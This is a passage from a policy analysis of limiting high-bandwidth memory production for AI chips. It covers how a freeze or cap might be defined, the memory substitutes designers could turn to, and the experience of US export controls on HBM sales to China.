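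The speed attached to a name also changes. When JEDEC (2024) was finishing the HBM4 standard, its members had agreed on speeds of up to 6.4 gigabits per second. The published standard allows 8, and Micron's stacks run at about 11. A law that banned "HBM4" also might not cover memory with newer names, such as SPHBM4, which has its own standard number, or HBM4E. According to the component distributor Ersa Electronics, in *HBM4 compared to HBM4E* (2026), HBM4E had no common JEDEC standard in June 2026.

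JEDEC's members include the memory makers and their customers, and an Nvidia director chaired the committee that wrote the HBM4 standard. If a law allowed whatever JEDEC calls HBM3E at the time, the companies under the freeze could change the limit by revising the standard. To prevent this, the law would have to refer to a fixed edition of the standard and set a maximum speed.

Stack height is easier to verify because inspectors can count the dies. But a height limit would restrict capacity but not bandwidth, since JEDEC's HBM4 standard gives a four-die stack the same interface as a 16-die one. Even capacity could keep growing as makers fit more memory onto each die. A 12-die HBM4E stack already holds as much as SK Hynix's 16-die HBM4 stack.

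A limit on bandwidth per stack would apply to any product regardless of its name, so it would cover SPHBM4, which moves as much data as HBM4. Makers could respond by splitting the connections and dies of one fast stack between two slower ones, which is another reason to limit the bandwidth of the whole package.

US export rules instead limit a stack's bandwidth divided by its footprint. With the footprints above, HBM3E delivers about 11 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and HBM4 running at 11 gigabits per second per pin delivers about 20. Splitting a stack in two would not lower this figure, because each half would also cover less area. A maker could bring an HBM4 stack down to HBM3E's level by surrounding it with blank silicon until it covered about 247 square millimetres. Eight such stacks would cover about as much area as 18 HBM3E stacks, so the rule would still limit the bandwidth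 in a package of a given size, but it would not stop designers from using larger packages.

Micron's planned vertical HBM would complicate any of these rules. It would sit on top of the processor, so a law about memory mounted beside a processor would not cover it. Micron expects to use it together with ordinary HBM around the processor's edges.

Base dies that do some of the processor's work are even harder to regulate. fnnews (2026) reports that Samsung has presented a roadmap for base dies that can handle AI computing. During decoding, such a base die could read a conversation's KV cache and send the processor only the result. The connections to the processor would carry little data, so the stack would appear slow in a test of external bandwidth even though the base die was reading memory at full speed. Ma and Patterson estimate that computing on the base die would use the same memory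 bandwidth as ordinary HBM with a half to a third of the power.

Nvidia's planned version, NVHBM, moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages reading and writing, from the processor to the base die. Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM* reports that Nvidia wants TSMC to make these base dies for all three memory makers with a 3-nanometre process. The move would leave more room on the processor for arithmetic, according to Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*. One analyst dismissed NVHBM as more marketing than technology, but the same approach could improve AI chips even if memory were frozen at one generation and got no faster.

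The most complete definition would limit how fast all the memory dies in a package can send data to any logic, including the base die. It would also restrict the base die to passing signals, testing and repair. If governments also wanted to limit capacity, they would have to state that limit separately. Otherwise, makers could put sixteen 4 GB dies behind an HBM3E interface, and eight such stacks would give a chip 512 GB.

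### Comparing a freeze with a volume cap

How much a freeze achieves depends on how fast memory would otherwise improve. Fireside Alpha (2026) describes a Micron slide showing HBM bandwidth doubling every two years while arithmetic speed triples. At that rate, better memory gives each year's chips about 1.4 times the bandwidth of the previous year's.

The earlier calculation of the stock of compute assumed that, without limits, the total bandwidth added each year would double. If a freeze removed the 1.4-fold improvement per chip and nothing else changed, the yearly addition would grow only 1.4-fold. After three years, the stock would be 5.7 times today's level instead of 11.6 times, a delay of just under a year. Holding production constant would cause a delay of 21 months. The freeze would delay pre-training much less, because pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

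A freeze could even increase the number of chips. Samsung said on its October 2026 earnings call that each gigabyte of HBM will displace more ordinary DRAM because HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Under a freeze, makers would avoid that loss and continue with a product they already know how to make.

If older HBM displaces three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte and newer HBM displaces four, a freeze would let makers produce a third more HBM from the same wafers. Total bandwidth would still be about 41 per cent lower with HBM3E than with HBM4 at 11 gigabits per second. But if TSMC could supply the logic dies and packaging, the extra memory would allow a third more chips to be built, raising total arithmetic speed by a third. The freeze would then be counterproductive for governments worried mainly about pre-training.

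Makers could increase output further by moving HBM3E to a newer DRAM process. Micron expects its next process, due in the second half of 2027, to fit about 25 per cent more memory into the same area. A freeze that allowed this would hold the speed of HBM constant but let the supply grow.

The freeze would be most useful alongside a cap in gigabytes. If memory production stayed constant, freezing bandwidth per gigabyte at the B300's level would limit the stock of bandwidth after three years to 3.3 times today's level. Under the cap alone, the stock could reach 6.4 times today's level. A cap on total bandwidth would achieve the same result with one rule, so governments that could enforce such a cap would have little need for a freeze.

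A freeze at HBM3E would have been easy to introduce in 2025, but it would be harder now because all three makers have Nvidia's approval for HBM4 and Rubin depends on it. JEDEC designed HBM4 so that one memory controller can work with both HBM3 and HBM4, but the stacks have different footprints and need different interposers. TechSoda describes HBM as a custom component tied to one generation of AI chip. Nvidia would therefore have to redesign and retest Rubin's package before the chip could use HBM3E.

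A freeze at today's HBM4 speeds would avoid that disruption and stop HBM4E before mass production. An eight-stack package would stay at 22.5 terabytes per second. HBM4E would raise that to about 29 to 33, so the freeze would initially prevent a gain of 27 to 45 per cent. Governments would have to act soon, because Samsung plans to process up to 50,000 HBM4E wafers a month in 2027, according to MegaObzor's *Память HBM4E от Samsung успешно протестирована в видеокартах NVIDIA серии Rubin Ultra* (2026).

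### Research during a freeze

Much of the research behind new HBM also serves other products, so it would remain legal and continue under a ban on better HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap* reports that Micron will use its next DRAM process for computers, phones and graphics cards as well as HBM5. Samsung expects its equivalent process as early as the end of 2027 (TechNews' *三星加速布局 1D DRAM，目標 2027 年底量產鎖定 HBM5 應用* (2026)). Micron also plans to bond wafers together in flash storage and in a later DRAM process. It wants to have 3D DRAM, which would stack memory cells within a die, "ready to implement" when the costs make sense.

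Development work that is useful only for HBM would probably slow down, because makers would have less reason to pay for new base dies, cooling blocks and taller stacks that they couldn't sell for years. Their spending would depend on when they expected the freeze to end. With a fixed end date, the three makers would compete to have the best product ready on that day, and each could skip the generations in between. A freeze from 2027 to the end of 2029 would end just as HBM6 is due on Micron's roadmap.

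Moving from laboratory samples to mass production takes time. Samsung sent out HBM4E samples in May 2026, passed Nvidia's tests in September and expects to increase output in the second half of 2027, more than a year after the first samples. Makers also find many causes of failure only when they produce in quantity. HBM4E is a modest step from HBM4, yet Wang (2026), in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*, describes it as harder to manufacture at scale. A jump of several generations would probably bring low yields at first.

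Governments could lengthen this final stage by banning memory makers from giving customers samples, as well as from selling to them. Makers could still experiment, but Nvidia couldn't test the stacks or finish a chip that uses them until the freeze ended. If the law allowed samples, chip designers and memory makers could do that work during the freeze and start production almost immediately afterward.

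In the earlier example, the stock of bandwidth reaches 5.7 times today's level after a three-year freeze. If the freeze then ended and new chips immediately had the bandwidth they would have had without it, the stock would rise to about 17.8 times today's level in the fourth year, compared with 23.7 times if there had been no freeze. If makers needed that whole year to bring better memory into production, the stock would reach only 8.7 times. Chips sold during the freeze would keep their slower memory until their owners replaced them. Governments could make the increase more gradual by allowing one new generation of memory every year or two.

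## How chip designers and AI developers could adapt to scarce memory

A cap or a freeze would push buyers to get more work out of each gigabyte of HBM or to replace it. They began doing both in 2026, when memory was scarce even though no law limited it. Their choices are evidence of how they would respond to a cap, although a limit they expected to last would give them more reason to invest in slow or expensive alternatives.

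### Less memory on each chip

The easiest change is to put fewer memory dies in each stack. Going from twelve dies to eight cuts a chip's memory capacity by a third without changing its bandwidth. Nvidia originally announced that Rubin Ultra, the chip due to follow Rubin in 2027, would have 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reports that Nvidia has since tested versions with 192 GB and 256 GB, and some with fewer stacks. Eight stacks of eight dies would provide 192 GB with 3 GB HBM4 dies, or 256 GB with 4 GB HBM4E dies.

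TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) attributes the tests to the expected DRAM shortage and to doubts about whether HBM4E will pass validation on time. Several cloud companies are also considering using less HBM in the chips they design themselves. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reports that by September Nvidia was leaning towards eight-die stacks.

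Under a cap in gigabytes, using stacks of eight dies instead of twelve would let designers build 50 per cent more chips from the same memory. If TSMC could supply the logic dies and packaging, pre-training capacity would rise by up to 50 per cent. In the earlier decoding example, total output would rise by only about 10 per cent, because cutting each chip's memory from 288 to 192 GB lowers its output by about 27 per cent. A cap that counts each stack by its capacity or its bandwidth, whichever is larger, would prevent most of these gains, because a shorter stack with the same bandwidth would use almost as much of the quota.

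Nvidia has also lowered the specifications of Rubin. In its eight-chip system, memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and bandwidth fell by 26 per cent, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, according to *Nvidia пришлось урезать характеристики ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia Rubin* (2026). Training speed at FP8 fell by only 7 per cent. For the larger 72-chip rack, Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that Nvidia lowered the required speed of each HBM4 connection from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second. The lower requirement probably lets memory makers sell stacks that would have failed at the higher speed.

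Competition limits how much memory a designer can cut. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so customers who serve long conversations could switch to AMD if Nvidia cut too much. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) also points out that operators need more chips to run a large model if each chip has less memory. A model with 1 TB of weights would need six chips with 192 GB each to hold the weights, not counting the memory needed for conversations.

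### Fewer bits per weight and smaller caches

Developers can also shrink a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This reduces both the memory the model needs and the data the chip has to read. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, compresses weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, and needs only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion weights. That model takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is more than a B300 can hold, and about 88 GB at 4 bits.

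The numbers a model calculates as it runs are harder to compress than its weights. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of these numbers are around a hundred times larger than the rest, so rounding them all to 8 bits causes serious errors. Developers avoid these errors by keeping the outliers at higher precision or by rescaling the weights to compensate.

In the decoding example, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would raise output by about 26 per cent. If developers also halved the number of bits in the KV cache, the chip could produce 2.5 times as many tokens. With both changes, a chip with half the memory and half the bandwidth would produce as many tokens as the original chip did without them. That would offset a large cut in HBM for decoding, as long as the quality of the model's answers did not fall.

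Different attention designs shrink the cache further. In the original design, every attention head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set, which is the main reason the cache for a 4,096-token conversation takes up 0.54 GB in Llama 3 8B but 2.1 GB in the older and slightly smaller Llama 2 7B. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, stores a compressed version of the keys and values, making the cache roughly a tenth the size it would be in the original design. Developers can quantize a finished model, but they usually have to train a new one to change the attention design.

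These methods would weaken a cap less than their ratios suggest, because developers adopted many of them before 2026. Grouped-query attention is the default in several major model families, and recent Nvidia chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers. Today's demand for HBM already reflects much of the saving, and a developer that has gone from 16 bits to 4 can't make the same fourfold saving again.

Mixture-of-experts models mainly save memory bandwidth. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, so a chip serving one conversation reads about 72 per cent less data per token than it would for an ordinary model of the same size. The chip still has to hold all the weights, which take up 93 GB at 16 bits each. Memory that is large and cheap but fairly slow would suit such models.

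Operators can also move the cache of an idle conversation to cheaper memory and bring it back when the user replies. The 131,072-token conversation in the earlier example has a 42.9 GB cache, which would take about 0.4 seconds to return over a 100 GB/s link. The cache of an active conversation can't stay in the cheaper memory, because the chip rereads it for every token and would generate only about two tokens per second over that link.

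### Separate chips for reading prompts

Many operators now process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. Arithmetic speed is usually the main limit on processing prompts, so the chips that do it need less memory bandwidth. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a chip for processing prompts, Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. GDDR7 is cheaper than HBM and doesn't need CoWoS packaging.

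In March 2026 Nvidia shelved Rubin CPX, its chip for the prefill stage of inference. Ian Buck, a Nvidia vice-president, said in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that the chip was still a good idea but that Nvidia wanted to concentrate on faster decoding that year. According to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, as reported in 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, Nvidia has since revived the project with 168 GB of HBM4 in place of the graphics memory, and production will begin in the first quarter of 2027.

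Kuo says Nvidia recommends one CPX for every ordinary Rubin chip. The CPX would read the prompt, build the cache and send it over Ethernet to the Rubin chip, which would write the answer. Together the two chips would have 456 GB of HBM, 21 per cent less than two ordinary Rubin chips, and nearly the same arithmetic speed. If the CPX had kept its original graphics memory, the pair would have needed 50 per cent less HBM.

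Nvidia's change of plan is evidence against GDDR7 as a substitute for HBM. The company was so short of HBM that it considered cutting Rubin Ultra's memory, yet it chose HBM for a chip that needs less bandwidth than most. A cap on HBM might lead Nvidia to return to the GDDR7 design, but it would have to redesign the chip again, and memory makers were still expanding GDDR7 production in early 2026.

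### Replacing a B300's memory with phone or graphics memory

Some AI chips already use low-power DRAM (LPDDR), the type of memory found in phones. Intel's Crescent Island, an air-cooled 350-watt card for running trained models, can carry up to 480 GB of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Multiplayer.it's *Intel sfida NVIDIA con la GPU per l'IA a basso consumo* (2026) reports that Intel's own version will have 160 GB and that customers were to receive samples in the second half of 2026. Qualcomm's AI200 card carries 768 GB, according to 聯合新聞網's *高通 Dragonfly AI200解決方案 宣布攜手 Cirrascale 開放客戶評估*, and Qualcomm opened it to selected customers for evaluation in November 2026.

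Both cards can hold more data than a B300, so capacity is not the problem. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for the capacity, bandwidth and power of each type of memory. The next table uses these figures to show how many units of each type would match both the capacity (288 GB) and the bandwidth (8 terabytes per second) of one B300.

| Memory | Units for 288 GB | Units for 8 TB/s | Total capacity when both match | Total power |
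|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack (48 GB, 1,638 GB/s) | 6 | 5 | 288 GB | 240 W |
| LPDDR5 module (16 GB, 51 GB/s) | 18 | 157 | 2,512 GB | about 470 W |
| DDR5 module (64 GB, 51 GB/s) | 5 | 157 | 10,048 GB | about 1,900 W |

Eighteen LPDDR5 modules would match the B300's memory capacity and use only 54 watts, but they would have about an eighth of its bandwidth. Matching its bandwidth would take 157 modules, which would use twice as much power as HBM4. If each module took up 170 square millimetres, they would cover about 270 square centimetres of circuit board, while the B300's eight stacks cover about 9. They would also need about 10,000 data connections across the board, far more than a designer could fit around one processor.

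A design using GDDR7 would need fewer chips because each connection is much faster. If each chip held 3 GB and delivered 128 GB per second, it would take 63 chips to match the B300's bandwidth and 96 to match its capacity. At the same size per chip, 96 chips would cover about 160 square centimetres.

Designers would spread the memory over several slower cards. If Crescent Island's 480 GB ran at the speed in the table, one card would have about 1.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of one B300 would take six cards, with a combined power limit of 2,100 watts and six processors instead of one. This setup could suit an operator who serves many users and can accept slow answers, but it would be a poor way to train a frontier model.

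Matching HBM's bandwidth with LPDDR also takes more wafers than making the HBM. At a trade ratio of three to one, the HBM in a B300 displaces 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, whereas the 157 LPDDR5 modules needed to replace it contain 2,512 GB, nearly three times as much. If each module had 50 per cent more bandwidth, the total would fall to 1,680 GB, still almost twice as much as the HBM displaces.

LPDDR was also scarce in 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) estimates that the three makers' early plans for 2027 would give Nvidia only about 60 per cent of the LPDDR it needed. Nvidia responded by halving the LPDDR on each Vera Rubin module, which pairs its Vera processor with Rubin chips, so it could build more modules. Cloud companies and server makers had already reduced the ordinary memory in their servers in the first half of the year. Both responses spread the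 available memory over more machines without reducing total demand for it.

### Keeping the weights in on-chip SRAM

SRAM is memory built into the logic die from the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic circuits. It is very fast and saves energy, because fetching data from separate DRAM takes hundreds of times more energy than a calculation. But it takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip can hold only a little. Two American companies, Groq and Cerebras, designed chips to run models from SRAM alone. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon became too large for these chips and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

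In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire many of its staff. The resulting chip, Groq 3, has 512 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB, less than half the memory of one B300. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fill eight racks, or about 2,000 chips.

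Nvidia intends the Groq chips to work alongside Rubin chips. Buck explained that the Groq chips hold the weights, while the Rubin chips hold the KV caches in HBM and do the attention calculations. Moving the weights out of HBM leaves more room for conversations. In the decoding example, a chip that no longer had to store 100 GB of weights could serve 214 short conversations instead of 140, raising output by about half.

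Nvidia claims that a Groq rack paired with a Rubin rack produces 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack alone. The comparison includes the gain from replacing Blackwell with the newer Rubin chips, so it doesn't measure the benefit of Groq's SRAM by itself.

The Groq chips are already in production, so they could weaken a cap sooner than most other hardware. Samsung makes them with a 4-nanometre process and has raised output from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000. If each wafer yielded 60 good chips, 15,000 wafers would contain 450,000 GB of SRAM, about as much memory as 1,600 B300s. SRAM could therefore replace only a tiny part of the HBM that a cap would remove, but it could speed up decoding considerably for operators willing to pay for the extra advanced-node wafers.

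### High-bandwidth flash

Flash memory stores data in phones and solid-state drives and keeps it when the power is off. High-bandwidth flash would stack flash dies in much the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as HBM, with a read bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second. It would use up to 80 watts, twice as much as an HBM4 stack with the same bandwidth.

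Flash wears out after repeated writing, so it is unsuitable for a KV cache that changes with every token. Each read also takes microseconds, compared with less than a tenth of a microsecond for HBM, and fetches 4,096 bytes at a time, which wastes bandwidth when the chip needs only a few. Neither problem affects model weights, because operators rarely change them and chips read them in large blocks. Two stacks of flash could hold a terabyte of weights that would otherwise need 28 HBM stacks of 36 GB, although reading all the weights once would take about 0.3 seconds. This would slow a mixture-of-experts model less, since it reads only some of its weights for each token.

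Unlike most of the substitutes, high-bandwidth flash would use neither DRAM wafers nor advanced-node wafers. SanDisk proposed it and SK Hynix later joined the work, but Ma and Patterson still describe it as a research opportunity, with open questions about how software should handle slow reads and wear. Its makers would also have to compete for flash. TechInsights reports that flash suppliers are shipping almost everything they produce and still can't meet demand.

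### DRAM bonded to logic, and computing inside memory

Designers can also stack DRAM directly on a logic die. The connections then run vertically across the whole die instead of only along its edges, so they can be shorter and many more can fit. Heat is the main difficulty, because a stack has less surface to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly, which would be acceptable for decoding because decoding needs little arithmetic per byte.

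Qualcomm is developing a product of this type, called High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). It stacks LPDDR5X dies on a small processor that does the calculations needing the most bandwidth and sends only the results to the main chip. Hardwareluxx's *HBM-Alternative für Dragonfly* reports that Qualcomm has tested a two-layer version in the laboratory and plans four layers for the finished product. By Qualcomm's own figures, HBC has 18 times the bandwidth of plain LPDDR5X and moves more than five times as much data per watt as HBM4. Samples of the first AI chip to use it, the AI250, are due in the first half of 2027.

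HBC could get around a narrowly defined HBM cap because it uses phone memory, avoids the very thin dies of HBM, and connects to the main chip through an ordinary organic substrate instead of a CoWoS interposer. It would also avoid two current shortages. But Qualcomm hasn't published HBC's total bandwidth or capacity, and a successful two-layer test is weak evidence of what millions of stacks would cost to make.

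A more radical approach puts small processors inside the memory dies. One commercial example is Samsung's Aquabolt-XL, an HBM2 stack with four ordinary dies and four that contain processors. *AME-PIM* (Venieri, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which such memory ran 2.1 times faster than a conventional GPU with HBM and used 71 per cent less power. Aquabolt-XL's processors handle only 16-bit numbers and a few simple operations, and programmers have to write special code for them.

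Venieri and colleagues tested an HBM stack with built-in processors and measured 14.9 billion calculations per second on one of its 16 computing channels when it multiplied matrices. If every channel ran equally fast, eight stacks would do about 1.9 trillion a second, while the B300 does 5,000 trillion in the shorter FP8 format. Ma and Patterson say that software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB, and that the processors take up space that could have held data. These stacks provide fewer gigabytes per wafer, and a cap on HBM would cover them because they are a form of HBM.

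### How soon the substitutes would weaken a cap

The estimates in the last two columns are judgements based on each technology's progress by late 2026 and the inputs it uses.

| Adaptation | Status in late 2026 | When it could weaken a cap | Shortage it could worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dies per stack | Nvidia is testing it | Within a year | Logic dies and packaging |
| Fewer bits and smaller caches | Already common | Within a year, but much of the gain is already in use | None |
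| Groq 3 and similar SRAM chips | In production | Within a year, mainly for fast decoding | Advanced logic |
| Prompt-reading chips | Production expected in early 2027 | One to two years | Advanced logic |
| LPDDR cards | Customer trials | One to three years, mainly for slower work | Ordinary DRAM |
| High-bandwidth flash | In development | Three to five years | Flash |
| DRAM bonded to logic | Laboratory tests | Three to five years | Ordinary DRAM |
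| Computing inside memory | Limited commercial hardware | Unlikely within five years | HBM |

A cap on HBM would free DRAM wafers, which would make LPDDR more attractive. In the earlier example, cutting HBM output by 500 million gigabytes would remove the memory for about 1.7 million B300s, with a combined bandwidth of 13.9 million terabytes per second. If makers turned all 1.5 billion gigabytes of extra DRAM into LPDDR5 modules for AI chips, the modules would have a combined bandwidth of 4.8 million terabytes per second, about 35 per cent of the lost bandwidth. But phone, PC and server makers would take much of that memory, and each AI chip could use only a few dozen modules, so LPDDR would probably replace far less than a third of the lost bandwidth.

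Bonding the same DRAM to logic, as HBC does, could change this result. If HBC delivered 18 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as plain LPDDR, as Qualcomm claims, the freed wafers could supply about six times the bandwidth that the cap had removed. The claim may not hold at scale, but even a tenth of that bandwidth would replace more than half the loss. A cap that covered only HBM could therefore work for two or three years and then fail quickly as DRAM bonded to logic reached mass production.

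### Whether to restrict more than HBM

As with a freeze, governments should define the restricted memory by what it does. A suitable definition would cover any DRAM that is stacked in the same package as a processor, or bonded to one, and supplies data above a stated speed. It would count data sent to a base die or a small processor under the stack, so it would cover HBC.

The wider definition could affect phones, since Qualcomm also plans to use HBC in its Snapdragon processors. Governments could exempt packages below a certain bandwidth. If a phone's memory now moves 51 gigabytes per second, a version 18 times faster would move about 0.9 terabytes per second, so a threshold of 1 terabyte per second would exempt it. But a designer could then match the bandwidth of one B300 with nine exempt packages. Governments could prevent this by exempting only packages sold in phones and PCs, but they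 would then have to check where the packages went.

Restricting high-bandwidth flash would have little effect on buyers outside AI, because it has no established market there. However, a quota would need a separate unit for flash. Under a rule that counts the larger of capacity and bandwidth, a 512 GB flash stack would use 14 times as much of the quota as a 36 GB stack of HBM3E, although it reads only 1.3 times as fast. Counting flash by bandwidth alone would be fairer and would still limit its use as a substitute for HBM.

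Limiting all production of LPDDR or GDDR7 would be a mistake, because it would take memory away from phones, PCs and games consoles and so remove the main advantage of an HBM cap. Governments could instead count this memory towards the cap only when a manufacturer puts it on an AI card for data centres. They would then have to supervise every maker of such cards as well as the few memory makers. They would also have to decide how to treat the LPDDR beside ordinary server processors, where operators can store data from idle conversations. TrendForce expects AI servers to become the largest market for LPDDR between 2028 and 2030, so leaving LPDDR out of the cap altogether would become riskier each year.

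A memory cap is unsuited to SRAM, because every modern processor contains some and its bandwidth is misleadingly high. At 60 chips per wafer, the 15,000 wafers of Groq 3 would have almost twice the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, but very little memory capacity. If SRAM chips became a serious way around a cap, governments would have to limit the advanced-node wafers used to make them.

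## Enforcing a limit: inspection, and the experience of export controls on China

No government has limited how much HBM the world produces, but since December 2024 the United States has restricted who may buy it. This restriction is the best evidence of how buyers and rival producers would respond to a cap on production. It is weaker evidence about inspection, because US officials control where HBM stacks go, not how many the makers produce.

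### The US rule of December 2024

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the restriction in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Companies need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. BIS will normally refuse if the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in one of those places, and normally approve if not. The restriction also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Huawei can't legally buy the memory through one.

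Most HBM comes from South Korean companies, whose sales to China would not normally fall under US law. BIS controls these sales through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain foreign-made goods if the maker used US technology, software or tools. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that Samsung and SK Hynix use US equipment to make all their chips. Both therefore need a US licence to sell HBM to a Chinese customer.

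The rule covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, whether or not the stack follows a JEDEC standard. BIS stated that every stack then in production exceeded this level. Even HBM2E delivers about 4.2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, based on the speeds and footprints given earlier, so the threshold is far below the bandwidth density of the memory in any leading AI chip. BIS chose this measure because, as explained earlier, splitting a stack doesn't lower it.

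Stacks with a bandwidth density between 2 and 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre qualify for an exception. Makers may send them to packaging plants in China if the chip's designer buys them directly, no distributor handles them and the finished chip stays below the US limits for AI chips. CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold for the country-wide ban, but the official text sets it at 2. Officials told CSIS that they meant to keep allowing HBM2, a generation from 2016, under strict conditions.

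BIS left out memory that is already in the same package as a processor, because other rules cover finished AI chips. It did restrict some machines that make HBM, including one type that etches the holes for through-silicon vias and another that removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose them.

### Changes up to December 2026

The ban on selling HBM to Chinese companies was still in force in late 2026, but BIS had changed several related rules. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for finished chips with less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. Every 100,000 licensed H200s would bring 600,000 stacks of HBM3E into China, though Chinese chip designers still can't buy those stacks separately. The bandwidth limit is also a working example of a rule that applies to a whole package, and it separates the H200 from the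 B300, which exceeds it.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the data-centre controls don't cover HBM sold on its own. The rule matters more for packaging plants. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that chip fabs and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or meets other conditions. Packagers therefore have to check whose chips they are assembling, as they would under a worldwide limit on memory.

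A temporary licence from 2024, for companies whose supply chains run through China, was due to expire on 31 December 2026.

### The rush before the deadline

BIS released the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. That month Samsung shipped to China the estimated 7 million stacks mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI values at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. Micron estimates that the world spent $18 billion on HBM in 2024, or $1.5 billion in an average month. Chinese buyers therefore spent nearly as much on Samsung's stacks in December as the whole world spent on HBM in an average month.

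Chinese companies had begun buying long before BIS announced the rule. AI Frontiers reports that US officials had been signalling new controls for nine months, and that Huawei and the search company Baidu had already stored 6 million Samsung stacks by the announcement. Both stockpile figures are estimates by outsiders.

AI Frontiers calculates that the combined 13 million stacks could equip about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each. That figure includes no allowance for failures. If 70 per cent of packaged chips worked, as the same article assumes for Chinese-made HBM, the stockpile would yield about 1.1 million working chips.

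### The effect on Chinese chip output

The controls probably reduced the number of AI chips that Huawei could make, but there is no reliable public figure for the loss. The best evidence is rising prices. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a 2026 Reuters story carried by The Standard, reports that Huawei's older 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The price quoted for its new 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to above 250,000 yuan. Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers also raised their prices.

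HBM was scarce everywhere in 2026, so the controls don't account for the whole increase. But Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers relied increasingly on the grey market and typically paid several times what buyers elsewhere paid, a gap that a worldwide shortage can't explain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November a broker in Shenzhen quoted a price of about $4,000. If that was for one stack, it was 20 times the average price per stack of Samsung's December 2024 shipments, though the quote was probably for a different generation of HBM.

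Stan also reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it were short of processors, so memory was probably limiting at least some of its sales. The price increases came more than a year after the ban took effect, which is consistent with the stockpile having delayed the shortage.

### China's own HBM

Huawei says its newest chips use its own HBM, but it has not disclosed who makes the memory or where. The next table separates what companies have announced from press reports and estimates. Huawei's specifications come from the South Korean news site OhmyNews.

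| Product | Status | Known volume | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei HiBL 1.0 | In the Ascend 950PR (128 GB, 1.6 TB/s), planned for early 2026 | None | Huawei's specifications |
| Huawei HiZQ 2.0 | In the Ascend 950DT (144 GB, 4 TB/s), planned for the end of 2026 | None, but DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of these chips | Huawei's specifications and DeepSeek's announcement |
| CXMT HBM2 | In production by February 2026 | None | AI Frontiers |
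| CXMT HBM3E | In risk production in 2026 | None | Press report |
| All Chinese HBM, mainly HBM3 | Forecast for 2026 | About 7 million "dies" | AI Frontiers' best guess |

In risk production, a maker starts running wafers before customers have approved the product. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip company T-Head are testing CXMT's stacks and could use them in products in 2027. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were already mass-producing HBM4. OhmyNews also mentions a CXMT plan to use 20 per cent of its 2026 DRAM capacity for HBM, but gives no source.

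Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026. If he is right, AI Frontiers' forecast of 7 million is much too high as a count of whole stacks, though it would be easier to reconcile with his report as a count of single dies.

Huawei's brand names for its HBM don't prove that China made the memory dies, since the company also had Samsung stacks in storage. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that Huawei engineers are due to present an HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, but a conference paper isn't evidence of production.

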